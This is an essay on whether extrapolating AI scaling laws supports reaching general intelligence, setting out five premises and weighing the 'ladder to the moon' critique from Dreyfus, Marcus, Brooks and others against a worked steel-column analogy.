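# Can the scaling curve of a single method be projected to general intelligence? The ladder-to-the-moon argument

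## What does it mean to project a scaling curve to general intelligence?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's performance as a function of the resources used to build it. Researchers have fitted such formulas to language models, which learn to predict text. These models are neural networks, programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Over a wide range of sizes, bigger models have predicted text better, by roughly the amount the formula gives. Some people conclude from this that if the curve continues, the same kind of program, made large enough, will reach general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can. Critics answer that steady improvement doesn't show that a method can reach this goal, just as adding rungs makes a ladder taller but has never let anyone climb to the moon.

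### What is on the graph

The horizontal axis usually shows training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI for three OpenAI language models: about 4 × 10^21 operations for GPT-2 in 2019, about 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 in 2020, and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 for GPT-4 in 2023.

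The vertical axis shows loss, the average error of a model's predictions. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Loss is low when the piece that really comes next had a high probability. (Formally it is the average of minus the logarithm of that probability, so a perfect guesser would score zero.)

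A model's loss doesn't show which tasks it can do, so developers also report results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Benchmark scores can jump. According to Aschenbrenner, the best models got about 5% right on MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, when it came out in 2021, and 50% by the middle of 2022. Projections can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the benchmark, had concluded that bigger budgets and more parameters would be an impractical route to strong mathematical reasoning if existing trends held.

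The relation between compute C and loss L is usually a power law, L = a × C^(−b), where a and b are fitted constants. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − b × log C, which is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. This is why a power law looks straight when both axes are logarithmic, meaning that each equal step along an axis multiplies the value by the same factor.

Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that this independent writer published in 2020 in response to GPT-3, works with a = 2.57 and b = 0.048. Compute is in petaflop/s-days, each about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. GPT-3 took 3,640 of them, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.73. Ten times the compute gives 1.55, a hundred times gives 1.39, a thousand times 1.24. Every tenfold increase removes about a tenth of whatever loss is left. On logarithmic axes this looks like steady progress, and the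 price is easy to miss: on these numbers, halving the loss takes nearly 1.9 million times the compute. (Other fits add a floor, the irreducible loss, which no amount of scale removes.)

### Five premises

A line on a graph is not yet an argument. Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate about how soon general intelligence will arrive, reports that he has mostly failed to get confident people to spell out their reasoning steps. "What justifies this induction?" he asks, in capitals. Spelled out, the projection needs five premises:

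1. The fit premise: performance has followed a smooth curve over the range observed.
2. The continuation premise: the same curve holds beyond that range.
3. The supply premise: the resources needed to move along the curve will be available.
4. The bridge premise: improvement in the measured quantity brings improvement in general ability.
5. The target premise: general intelligence lies at a point on the curve that can be reached.

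If all five premises hold, enlarging the method will produce general intelligence. If any one fails, the conclusion doesn't follow. Without the fit premise, there is no line to extend. Gwern, who came to believe in scale, describes how the other four could fail. Logical reasoning and other subtle abilities might leave so faint a trace in text that a model would need more text than exists. The supply premise would then fail, and the curve would describe machines that nobody can build. The continuation premise would fail if models leveled off at poor performance because abstraction requires a different architecture. The bridge premise would fail if a model kept absorbing facts and surface patterns without learning to reason, even though the graph of loss would look perfect throughout. The remaining premise would fail if the necessary size were 100 orders of magnitude up the axis, because the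 target would exist but nobody would ever reach it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, makes a coarser distinction between whether the current trajectory continues and whether it points at the right destination. Continuation and supply bear on the trajectory, while bridge and target bear on the destination. Evidence about one does little to settle the other, so another decade of clean power laws would leave the destination as uncertain as before.

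If one of the premises is false, the curve gives no reason to expect general intelligence, though general intelligence could still be possible, or even near. Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would give all five together about a 33% chance. The premises are surely not independent, since visible progress attracts the money that pays for more compute, so the chance that all five hold could well be higher. People who agree on every point on the graph can still disagree widely about where the curve will go.

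### One recipe, only larger

The strong claim is that a single method will reach general intelligence if only its size changes, while the architecture, training objective and kind of data stay the same. The weak claim is that the field of AI will reach it, with new methods added along the way. Gwern makes a similar distinction, but his "weak scaling hypothesis" is narrower. It is the view, which he attributed to DeepMind, that researchers must find the right algorithms one by one, like the parts of a brain, and can then scale up each one.

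Researchers made this inference before there were scaling curves. In 1958 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written an early chess program and a program that proved theorems in logic, repeated a forecast that within ten years a computer would prove an important mathematical theorem and compose music of aesthetic significance. Dreyfus (1965), a philosopher and early critic of the field, quotes their grounds in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*: "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence". A year earlier Simon had said that the range of problems machines could handle would come to match the range of the human mind "in a visible future". The evidence was a handful of programs rather than a fitted curve, and Dreyfus records that the chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Newell, Shaw and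 Simon asserted the continuation and target premises but had little in place of the fit premise.

Gwern had a fitted scaling curve to project from. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and used a 2018 architecture that he considered obsolete. He had expected the curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters, but they had not bent at 175 billion. GPT-3 could also learn new tasks from a few examples in its input, an ability that nobody had built in. He concluded that "The scaling hypothesis regards the blessings of scale as the secret of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). On this view, once someone has an architecture that scales, ever larger networks will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour, because that is the easiest way for them to do well on all the data.

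Gwern's argument for the bridge premise follows a program as it learns to predict English one character at a time. A random guesser needs 8 bits per character, a bit being the information in one yes-or-no answer. Matching the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers this to around 5. Knowing which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together lowers it to a little under 3. At about 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. After that the gains look tiny. Always choosing the right pronoun for a named person, where a weaker model guesses between "he" and "she", saves less than 0.02 bits per character. People reach about 0.7 bits, and he attributes the remaining gap to common sense, causal reasoning and the understanding of other minds, since "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

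That argument also sets a target of human-level loss, but it does not settle how much understanding a model has at any higher loss, or whether a trainable model can reach the target. Gwern recognized this. He calls the reasoning "logically impeccable" but says it never convinced him, and that he changed his mind because GPT-3 worked. The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you* makes the same point as a criticism. It argues that enthusiasts need some idea of when a model is close enough, and that the usual case for expecting the next larger model to help rests entirely on GPT-3 having been meaningfully smarter than GPT-2.

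Gwern's numbers for that step need a correction. He says GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and asks what a further cut of about 30% might bring. But the 3.3 uses base-2 logarithms, while the 1.73 comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms. In natural-log units, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the improvement was roughly a quarter. This is only approximate because the two figures come from different collections of text. The correction partly helps his case, because the projected step is about as large as the one that had impressed him. But it would require a thousandfold increase in compute, while the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 took about a 75-fold increase.

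### New methods on the way

Aschenbrenner writes that expecting models that can do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". His projection combines several trends. Training compute grows about threefold a year, and better algorithms, which reach the same performance with less compute, contribute about another threefold. He also includes what he calls "unhobbling" gains, which come from changes such as giving a model tools, having it reason step by step, or training it on human ratings of its answers.

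He expects compute and algorithms together to increase "effective compute" 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, about as much as it increased from GPT-2 to GPT-4. His two yearly rates compound to only 10,000-fold in that time, so the remaining factor of ten has to come from the top of one of his ranges.

On the strong claim, Aschenbrenner is closer to the critics than the slogan suggests. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and a de-duplicated copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of much of the web, contains only some 30 trillion. Repeating the same text helps for a while and then stops helping. Aschenbrenner writes that without something new, the pretraining recipe would run out and developers would "plateau" despite their investments. In that case the supply premise fails for the single method, and his confidence rests on researchers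 finding a way around the shortage of text.

The debate between Tsvi and his opponent Abram takes the same turn. Abram begins with a naive extrapolation: GPT-2 wrote at the level of a middle-school pupil, GPT-3 of a high-school pupil, GPT-4 of an undergraduate, so models should soon pass the best humans. (Aschenbrenner's version of this ladder of school grades has GPT-2 as a preschooler, GPT-3 in elementary school and GPT-4 as a smart high-schooler. Both men add caveats, but when two supporters place the same models years apart, the vertical axis is not measuring much.) Tsvi objects that the training data come from humans, so progress could well stop within the human range. Abram accepts that this defeats the argument as written. He then falls back on the record of the laboratories, which moved from pure pretraining to training on human feedback in 2022, and in 2024 to reinforcement learning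 on problems whose answers a program can check. (Reinforcement learning means scoring a model's outputs and making the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.)

This is a reasonable fallback, but it relies on a different kind of evidence. A scaling law relates the loss of one recipe to its size, and has no term for the arrival of the next recipe. Aschenbrenner answers that algorithmic progress has its own trendline. Between 2012 and 2021, the compute needed for a given performance on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, fell about threefold a year, though the individual discoveries looked random. This supports the weak claim, but it only shows that the same task came to need less compute. It is less clear what the trend implies about abilities that no existing method has with any amount of compute.

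Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is harder to classify. Sarma and colleagues treat him as the prime example of a "scaling maximalist", someone who expects current architectures, more compute and AI-assisted research to be enough. In their account, he expects progress to come through a loop in which systems that are good at coding and research produce the next generation of systems. His recent essays emphasize that loop. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "since roughly this summer, AI has been advancing drastically fast". According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he sees AI systems beginning to help develop stronger ones across the industry, including at Anthropic.

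*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* appeared in November. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei used it to propose a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, to keep a model from moving on to its successor without human intervention. If machines help redesign their successors, the recipe changes, so this is a version of the weak claim in which machines do some of the inventing.

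The ladder argument is against the strong claim, that scaling a single method is enough to reach general intelligence. Someone who expects new methods already agrees that scaling the current one may fall short. The argument doesn't rule out reaching general intelligence by a different method, just as people reached the moon by rocket.

### What hangs on the answer

Many forecasts of general intelligence assume the disputed premises. One family of models, as Sarma and colleagues describe it, projects when available compute will match some anchor, typically an estimate of the brain's computing capacity. These models assume that this much compute would lead to general intelligence, so the dates they produce presuppose the bridge and target premises. The growth in compute, at least, can be observed. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At that pace,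 the 1.9-million-fold increase that halves the loss in Gwern's formula would take eight to ten years, if anyone could pay for it.

Sarma and colleagues put the spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion a year as of 2025. By comparison, the largest single project of the 1980s AI boom, the knowledge base Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. They read the present spending as an implicit forecast but warn against relying on it, because the firms that invest the most are often the ones that make the boldest predictions, and because a firm may spend simply out of fear that a rival will get there first.

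People who believe in the curve also fund further scaling, so the supply premise depends partly on how many people accept the argument. The premise could fail even if the science didn't change. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* describes Anthropic's stock-market listing as taking place amid fears of an AI bubble and doubts about whether the company's revenue will ever cover its debts.

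The curve may soon have a use in regulation too. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pretraining has improved over time and has proposed using the figure to pace AI development. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 corresponds to a perplexity of about 5.6, as if the model were choosing among five or six equally likely next pieces of text. A regulator who used perplexity to limit the pace of development would be relying on the bridge premise.

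## Where does the ladder-to-the-moon argument come from, and what does it claim?

The ladder argument is older than the scaling curves and began with machine translation. By 1954 researchers had an automatic dictionary, which replaced each part of a sentence in turn with its counterpart in another language, and good translation seemed close. Five government agencies spent about $16 million on the work over the next decade. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes, explained why so many people had wrongly thought a working system was "just around the corner". Researchers had quickly solved a large number of problems, but these were "just the simplest ones", and the few that remained were very hard.

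Bar-Hillel's point is that early success is weak evidence about how much work is left, because people tend to solve the easy problems first. Suppose a project consists of 100 problems, of which 80 take a day each and 20 take a year each. After 80 days the team has solved 80% of the problems but done only about 1% of the work. The argument doesn't show that the method has a ceiling or that translation needs different principles.

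### The man in the tree

Dreyfus also denied that intelligent activities lie on one continuum. He thought digital computers did well at rote association and at simple formal systems such as logic, where every rule is explicit. They could make only a little progress on complex formal systems such as chess, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially. They could not manage everyday activities at all, such as understanding a sentence in context, whose rules nobody can write down. He concluded that success in logic was no reason to expect success with language.

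Dreyfus was answering Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who had edited an anthology of early AI papers. They wrote that programs were still at the low end of the continuum of intelligence, but that nobody had produced evidence or proof of an insurmountable hurdle further along. Dreyfus rewrote their passage as the work of a fifteenth-century alchemist, with base metals in place of programs and the philosopher's stone in place of human intelligence, and it reads just as well. The alchemists also had an early success, distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt, but then spent several hundred years failing to turn lead into gold.

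Dreyfus brought up the moon on the last page of his text. He wrote that a person "hypnotized by the moon" and inching up the top branches of a tree would think it reactionary of someone to yell "Come down!", but would do better to climb down and work on discovering fire and the wheel. Dreyfus added that people did eventually make gold from lead, and had touched the moon, but only after they gave up alchemy for chemistry and then for nuclear physics. He did not call the goal impossible, but he thought it needed different principles and machines other than digital computers.

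He also thought that the ceiling was close, and that further optimism "borders on self-delusion". This was his riskiest claim, and it was wrong. Language models run on digital computers, and they translate and answer questions about ordinary text, which Dreyfus had said no digital computer could do. His defenders can reply that these models learn from examples, while the programs he criticized followed rules that a programmer had written. That is a fair defence of his tree comparison, but not of his claim about digital computers. Anyone who says that a method has a ceiling needs to define carefully what counts as the method.

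The error this argument describes later became known as the "first-step fallacy", a term that Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) credits to Bar-Hillel. The paper quotes Dreyfus, who defined it as the belief that the field has been moving along a continuum with AI at its end, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell's examples of systems announced as first steps include IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3.

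By 2012 Dreyfus was putting more weight on the evidence. He argued that calling something a first step assumes that a last step will succeed, and that limited early success is no basis for predicting this, because there may be a serious problem ahead that nobody has noticed. This is close to Bar-Hillel's position, and easier to defend than the claim that the boundary is near.

### Papert's reply

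Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, was furious about Dreyfus's 1965 report. In a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968), he separated three claims that he thought Dreyfus had conflated: that there is a limit somewhere, that the field was stagnating, and that the limit was not far beyond what programs could already do.

Papert argued that a limit "somewhere" has no bearing on research until someone can say where it is. Computers have limits, but so do people, since nobody can draw a round square. To the charge of stagnation, he replied that Dreyfus had given no measure of progress and had relied mostly on old papers from anthologies. A chess program beat Dreyfus while his report was in press. Papert compared AI to aviation, whose pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while the people working on supersonic airliners could not build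 or fly one themselves. A maturing field breaks up into narrow technical problems, and an outsider who looks only for finished machines will mistake this for stagnation.

His most important objection is to the idea that the limit was near. According to Papert, Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm as proof that the problem had no solution. One example is finding an item in a long list. Dreyfus wrote as if a computer had to check the items one by one, decided that this would take too long, and drew conclusions about all digital computers. (If the list is in alphabetical order, a program can find one entry among a million in about 20 comparisons.)

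Papert also objected that Dreyfus had ignored the size of the machines. Even if the failures showed that the tasks were beyond the computers of the day, he wrote, they left open whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. He said Dreyfus's theory allowed "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'".

This is an early form of the case for scale, and I think Papert has the better argument about the near boundary. But he argued only that larger machines might do better, which is a much weaker claim than that they will reach human intelligence. His complaint about limits that nobody can locate also applies to supporters of scaling who say that general intelligence lies somewhere up the curve, and it's fair to ask them where.

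### Ladders, aeroplanes and skyscrapers

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has made this case against deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He was already making it in 2012, long before GPT-3. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), he repeats his 2012 claims that deep learning lacked ways of representing causes, had no obvious way to make logical inferences, and would probably struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling". He adds that he hates the notion that deep learning might reach general intelligence by itself with "a little more time and a little more data".

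Marcus thinks neural networks lack symbol manipulation, which means applying explicit rules to variables, and he wants to combine the two. Someone who knows the rule x = y + 2 can apply it to any value of y, including values they have never seen. He argued that the usual kind of network needs many examples to approximate such a rule. He conceded to Tom Dietterich, one of the founders of machine learning, that nobody had formally proved any limit on deep learning, but he thought its observed failures were strong evidence of one. Half a century earlier, Feigenbaum and Feldman had also appealed to the absence of a proof.

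In Edge's *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions in Artificial Intelligence?*, from 2016, Marcus instead describes deep learning with big data as a "local maximum", like the top of a hill from which every small step leads down, although there is a higher hill elsewhere. A curve that keeps improving is evidence against a local maximum, where progress stops, but it is consistent with the ladder argument, because a ladder can keep getting taller without reaching the moon.

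The ladder image comes from the closing line of *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), where Marcus writes that the field is "mostly chasing ladders to the moon". He was assessing his own 2022 essay, which made two objections to scaling laws. The first, against the bridge premise, was that the measures that had improved were about predicting words, which is not the same as comprehension. The second, against the continuation premise, was that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, much like Moore's law, the long trend in chip production. He thought that general intelligence needed a "paradigm shift", not that it was impossible.

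Marcus has since made both a stronger claim and a milder one. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) declared that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after about half a trillion dollars of investment. But the absence of AGI in 2025 is also what one would expect if Aschenbrenner's projection for 2027 were right. In December 2025, he said that the real strength of language models was in building the foundation for AGI, as Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports. This is milder than the ladder comparison because it treats language models as part of what AGI will be built on.

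The roboticist Rodney Brooks offers what he calls a more sophisticated version of the ladder story. Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, compares the work since 1956 to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. Aeroplanes changed war, trade and travel, and he expects AI to change the world as much. But human-level intelligence is on the moon, and no improvement to the basic architecture over the next hundred years will get there. Rockets use different principles. (A wing needs air, and there is none on the way.)

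Brooks adds that nobody knows how deep the "gravity well" is. If the Earth were twice as wide, he writes, today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit, and at four times the width chemical rockets might never be enough. For planets of the same density, surface gravity and orbital speed are both proportional to diameter, and the fuel needed grows exponentially with speed. To reach orbital speed on Earth, a single-stage rocket with an exhaust speed of 4.5 kilometres per second must weigh about 6 times as much with its fuel as without, ignoring air resistance and other losses. On the same assumptions, the ratio is about 34 on the planet twice as wide and about 1,100 on the one four times as wide. So even the right kind of method might be too weak, and nobody could know this without a theory of the goal.

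Brooks is certain that the present method will fail, but he also says that nobody knows what would succeed. If we don't know what human-level intelligence requires, it is hard to be sure that today's methods lack it. He acknowledges that he started with the beliefs and then found an analogy that fitted them.

The jet-fuel version comes from Dwarkesh Patel's essay *Will scaling work?* (2023), but it isn't quite his own view. Patel, a podcaster, wrote the essay as a debate between two invented characters, Believer and Skeptic. Skeptic's main complaint is about supply. He says an AI that could write a scientific paper would need about 10^35 operations of training compute and about 100,000 times more data than there seems to be. He then argues that if models reason poorly after seeing as much data as a person would see in 20,000 years, even 2 billion years' worth might be too little, just as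 no amount of jet fuel will get an aeroplane to the moon. Here Skeptic grants the supply premise for the sake of argument and denies the target premise.

Believer replies that performance has improved consistently over eight orders of magnitude of compute, so we should expect the trend to last for the next eight. He also asks why progress should stall between mediocre and advanced reasoning, when models have already developed common sense and some ability to think across abstractions. I find this question better than the extrapolation, because we know why an aeroplane can't leave the atmosphere, and Skeptic has no comparable explanation of why language models would stall, although the amount of data they need is a reason to suspect they might. Skeptic's claim that nobody has shown how reinforcement learning could increase a model's underlying abilities is also dated, since he makes it nine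 months before OpenAI's first reasoning model.

Patel himself thinks that a model at the irreducible loss could automate most cognitive labour, so he accepts the target premise. He is unsure whether anyone can get close to that loss without a new source of data. He puts a 70% probability on reaching AGI by 2040 through scaling, better algorithms and better hardware, and 30% on Skeptic being right about language models and anything roughly like them. Because the 70% includes better algorithms, it applies to the weak claim.

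The physicist David Deutsch thinks AGI research lacks an understanding of how intelligence works. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he writes that the field has made no progress in six decades. He also argues that AGI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object. So Deutsch, unlike Dreyfus, cannot blame digital computers for the lack of progress. He thinks trying to create AGI without knowing how intelligence works makes no more sense than adding floors to a skyscraper until it flies. Patel's Believer replies that the steam engine came a century before a full understanding of thermodynamics. Invention has sometimes preceded theory, but that doesn't show it will do so with AGI.

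### The argument at its strongest

The best version of the argument combines Bar-Hillel's caution with the image of the ladder. A method can improve steadily on some measure and still be unable to reach a goal at any feasible size. Its record of improvement may look the same whether or not the goal is within reach, so anyone who projects the curve to general intelligence needs to give a further reason to think the curve reaches it.

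This version grants the fit, continuation and supply premises. Every rung makes the ladder taller, and there may be plenty of wood. The dispute is over the bridge and target premises, and the images differ over which one fails. A longer ladder does end nearer to the moon, so its height is a reasonable measure of progress, but the target premise fails because the moon is 384,000 kilometres away. In the skyscraper image, the bridge premise fails because making a building taller brings it no closer to flying, so height is the wrong thing to measure.

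The ladder argument also does not claim that scaling will fail. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do make that claim in *AI scaling myths*, where they see "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". The ladder argument alone can't support this, so they also argue that people have misunderstood what is predictable about scaling, that developers may already be at the limit of high-quality training data, and that the industry is under pressure to make models smaller. These objections are mostly about whether scaling trends will continue and whether there is enough data, so evidence on either could prove them wrong.

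### Ladders with people on the rungs

Supporters of projection also have a ladder, made up of school grades. In his debate with Tsvi, Abram's version runs from GPT-1 at the elementary school level in June 2018 to Claude 3 Opus at the graduate school level in March 2024. He argued at first that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level.

Here the rungs are human levels of education, so the best human performance is on the ladder by definition, only a rung or two above the latest model, whereas the rungs on the ladder to the moon measure height, and the top is nowhere near the goal. Most of the disagreement comes from this choice of rungs. Calling GPT-4 an undergraduate assumes much of the bridge premise, because an undergraduate has usually mastered what younger pupils know. Abram himself notes that GPT-4 scored very well on the mathematics part of the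 SAT, the American college admission test, but still made elementary-school mistakes in arithmetic.

After accepting Tsvi's objection about human data, Abram set a separate limit for each training method, which amounts to describing several ladders, each longer than the last. Pretraining can at best match what people can produce in large quantities. Training on human feedback can at best improve answers until people can no longer tell a better one from a worse one. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can go further, because the grading doesn't depend on human judgment.

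In Narayanan and Kapoor's "ladder of generality", each rung is a successive method in AI, and nobody knows how many rungs there are. A scaling curve covers only one rung. Investors are already funding candidates for the next rung. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* lists world models, which learn to predict how an environment behaves, pure reinforcement learning, and neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods, as Marcus has long wanted.

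## How much can the ladder analogy prove?

A ladder is simple enough that we can work out exactly how it grows and where it fails. To keep the calculations short, we treat the ladder as a solid round steel column standing on firm ground with its top unsupported. The author calculated the figures below from textbook values for ordinary structural steel.

### A column with a scaling law

A tall, thin column fails by buckling. Once it leans a little, the weight of its upper part bends it further, while the stiffness of the steel pushes it back towards the vertical. Above a certain height the weight wins. A. G. Greenhill worked out that height in 1881, and estimated that a pine with a trunk 20 inches across can't grow taller than about 300 feet. For a solid round column of radius r, his formula for the greatest height h comes to

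h = (1.96 × E × r² / (ρ × g))^(1/3)

Here E is the stiffness of the steel (200 gigapascals), ρ is its density (7,850 kilograms per cubic metre) and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A rod with a radius of 5 centimetres can stand about 23 metres tall and weighs 1.4 tonnes.

To go higher, the builder has to make the column thicker. According to the formula, r² grows in proportion to h³. The volume of steel is π × r² × h, so it grows in proportion to h⁴, and doubling the height takes 16 times the steel. A column of 233 metres weighs about 14,000 tonnes, and one of 2.3 kilometres about 144 million tonnes. On logarithmic axes they all lie on a straight line with a slope of one quarter. (This is a far more generous curve than Gwern's formula for loss.)

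The base of a steel column gives way when the column is about 3.2 kilometres tall. Each square metre at the bottom carries the steel directly above it, which exerts a pressure equal to its density times gravitational acceleration times its height, and ordinary steel starts to deform permanently at around 250 megapascals. Making the column wider doesn't help, because the extra steel at the bottom has to support the extra steel above it.

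The column that gives way contains about 370 million times as much steel as the 23-metre rod. For a perfectly straight column out of the wind, the power law is exact over that whole range. An analyst with data on every column up to 3 kilometres would find no scatter in the data and no bend in the trend. The fit premise could hardly have better support, but the continuation premise would fail within the next few hundred metres.

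Nothing in the data warns of this, because Greenhill's formula contains the stiffness of steel but not its strength. Someone who measured the pressure at the base would see it climbing towards a known limit, but it takes a theory of materials to think of measuring it. (Theory can go wrong too. Leonhard Euler concluded in 1778 that a column supported at both ends would never buckle under its own weight, found his own result suspicious, and then made a numerical slip when he corrected it.)

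If the steel never gave way, a column that followed the power law all the way to the moon would have about 50 times the mass of the sun and be much wider than it is tall. So the target premise would fail even if the continuation premise held.

A builder could taper the column so that each level is just wide enough to carry what stands on it. This removes the fixed limit on height, but the cross-section has to grow tenfold for every 7.5 kilometres of height, so the amount of steel grows exponentially. Gravity weakens with height, so the whole climb to the moon, leaving aside the Earth's rotation, is equivalent to only about 6,300 kilometres at surface gravity. That is still about 1,930 times the 3.2 kilometres that an untapered column can reach. More steel always makes the tapered column taller but never gets it to the moon, because the base would need about e^1,930 times the area of the tip,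 a number with more than 800 digits.

A rocket follows the same kind of law. Leaving the Earth takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometres per second, roughly 2.5 times an exhaust speed of 4.5 kilometres per second. Ignoring losses, a single-stage rocket must therefore weigh about 12 times as much with its fuel as without it. The curves for the tapered column and the rocket have the same shape, but the exponent is 1,930 for the column and 2.5 for the rocket, so we can't tell from the shape which of them reaches the moon.

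### How much a smooth record is worth

The column refutes the inference that a method will reach its goal because it has improved smoothly over many orders of magnitude. One counterexample is enough for that, and it doesn't have to resemble AI in any other way. But most people who project the curve would say only that the method will probably reach its goal, and one counterexample doesn't refute that weaker claim. I think a smooth record should raise our confidence at least a little, and the remaining question is how much.

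In an invented example, a curve must break somewhere in the next 20 orders of magnitude of compute, with an equal chance of breaking in each, and the goal lies 16 orders up. At the start, the chance that the curve lasts to the goal is 4 in 20, or 20%. After eight smooth orders it is 4 in 12, or 33%, because the curve can no longer break in the first eight. If the goal lies 19 orders up instead, the same eight orders raise the chance only from 5% to 8%. Smooth progress is therefore some evidence that the curve will last to the goal, but how much it raises the chance depends on the distance to the goal, which is made up in this example.

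The column also gives no reason to think that any other method will fail. A hiker's altitude rises steadily too, and a hiker can reach the summit. We reject the ladder because we know how far away the moon is and how strong steel is, so we can calculate that a steel ladder would not reach.

For AI, the distance to the moon would correspond to the point on the curve where a model has general intelligence. The ladder's strength would correspond to some property of the method that is the same at every size and limits how far the curve can go. People have proposed candidates for both, but there are no agreed values for dividing one by the other.

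Brooks comes close to conceding this. He writes that two hundred years ago nobody could have argued convincingly about whether chemical rockets would get us to the moon, because the relevant relationships between chemical reactions and the Earth's gravity were still unknown. Astronomers had a good estimate of the distance to the moon, but nobody knew how far chemical rockets could go, so someone in the 1820s who was certain that rockets would fail had no better grounds than someone who was certain they would succeed.

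He makes this point about the unknown technology he expects to replace deep learning, but doesn't apply it to deep learning itself. He writes of deep learning that "we surely know that we are not going to fly there on winged aircraft". Wings need air, but he offers no comparable fact about neural networks. He also held this belief before he had the analogy, so the analogy can't be his evidence for it.

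*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, proposes a default for people who know neither number. The best forecasts come from understanding the process. In an epidemic, for example, one can estimate how fast the disease spreads and how many people are left to infect. Without that understanding, the post recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If the era of scaling began in 2019, it should last about another seven years, with a 22% chance of ending within two. Anyone who says the trend will stop short of some level should therefore offer either a model or a reason to depart from this default.

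That's a fair demand to make of a critic who predicts failure. But Lindy's law only estimates how long a trend will last, and seven more years of progress might or might not reach general intelligence. The estimate can also be far off in a single case. After eight successful years, a builder who used ten times as much steel every year would expect about eight more, but the column would give way in roughly seven months.

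### When a likeness counts as evidence

To show that scaling will fall short, the ladder must be like AI in the respects that matter, not just serve as a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) surveys how philosophers have tried to say when such a likeness is good enough.

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out the two cases in parallel columns. Three terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes sort the rows. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, and the negative analogy of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the familiar case that may or may not have a counterpart in the new one. For the ladder, the table might look like this:

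| Steel column | One AI method, only larger | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| More steel gives more height | More compute has so far given lower loss | Positive |
| Height follows a power law over eight orders of magnitude | Loss has followed a power law over many orders of magnitude | Positive |
| The builder measures height, and wants height | Developers measure loss, and want general ability | Negative |
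| We know how far away the goal is | Nobody has an agreed figure for the distance | Negative |
| A taller column can do nothing new except reach higher | Larger models have gained abilities that nobody built in | Negative |
| The strength of the material stops growth far short of the goal | Unknown | Neutral |

A critic who predicts failure wants to infer that the last row also holds for scaling. Counting matches and differences in the other rows can't settle this, because shared features that have no bearing on the conclusion add no support, however many there are. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might well have inhabitants, since they orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, and several have moons. John Stuart Mill was unimpressed, because we knew so little about the properties that might matter.

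Hesse therefore asked for a causal connection. In the familiar case, the known similarities should be causally related to the further feature, and the two cases should not differ in anything essential to that relation. (She also wanted similarities that anyone could observe without a theory, which would rule out most analogies in mathematics.)

Paul Bartha's later account keeps the idea but drops the insistence on causes. He has two conditions:

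- *Prior association*: in the familiar case, there is a clear connection between the known similarities and the further feature.
- *Potential for generalization*: there is reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, and no critical difference stands in the way.

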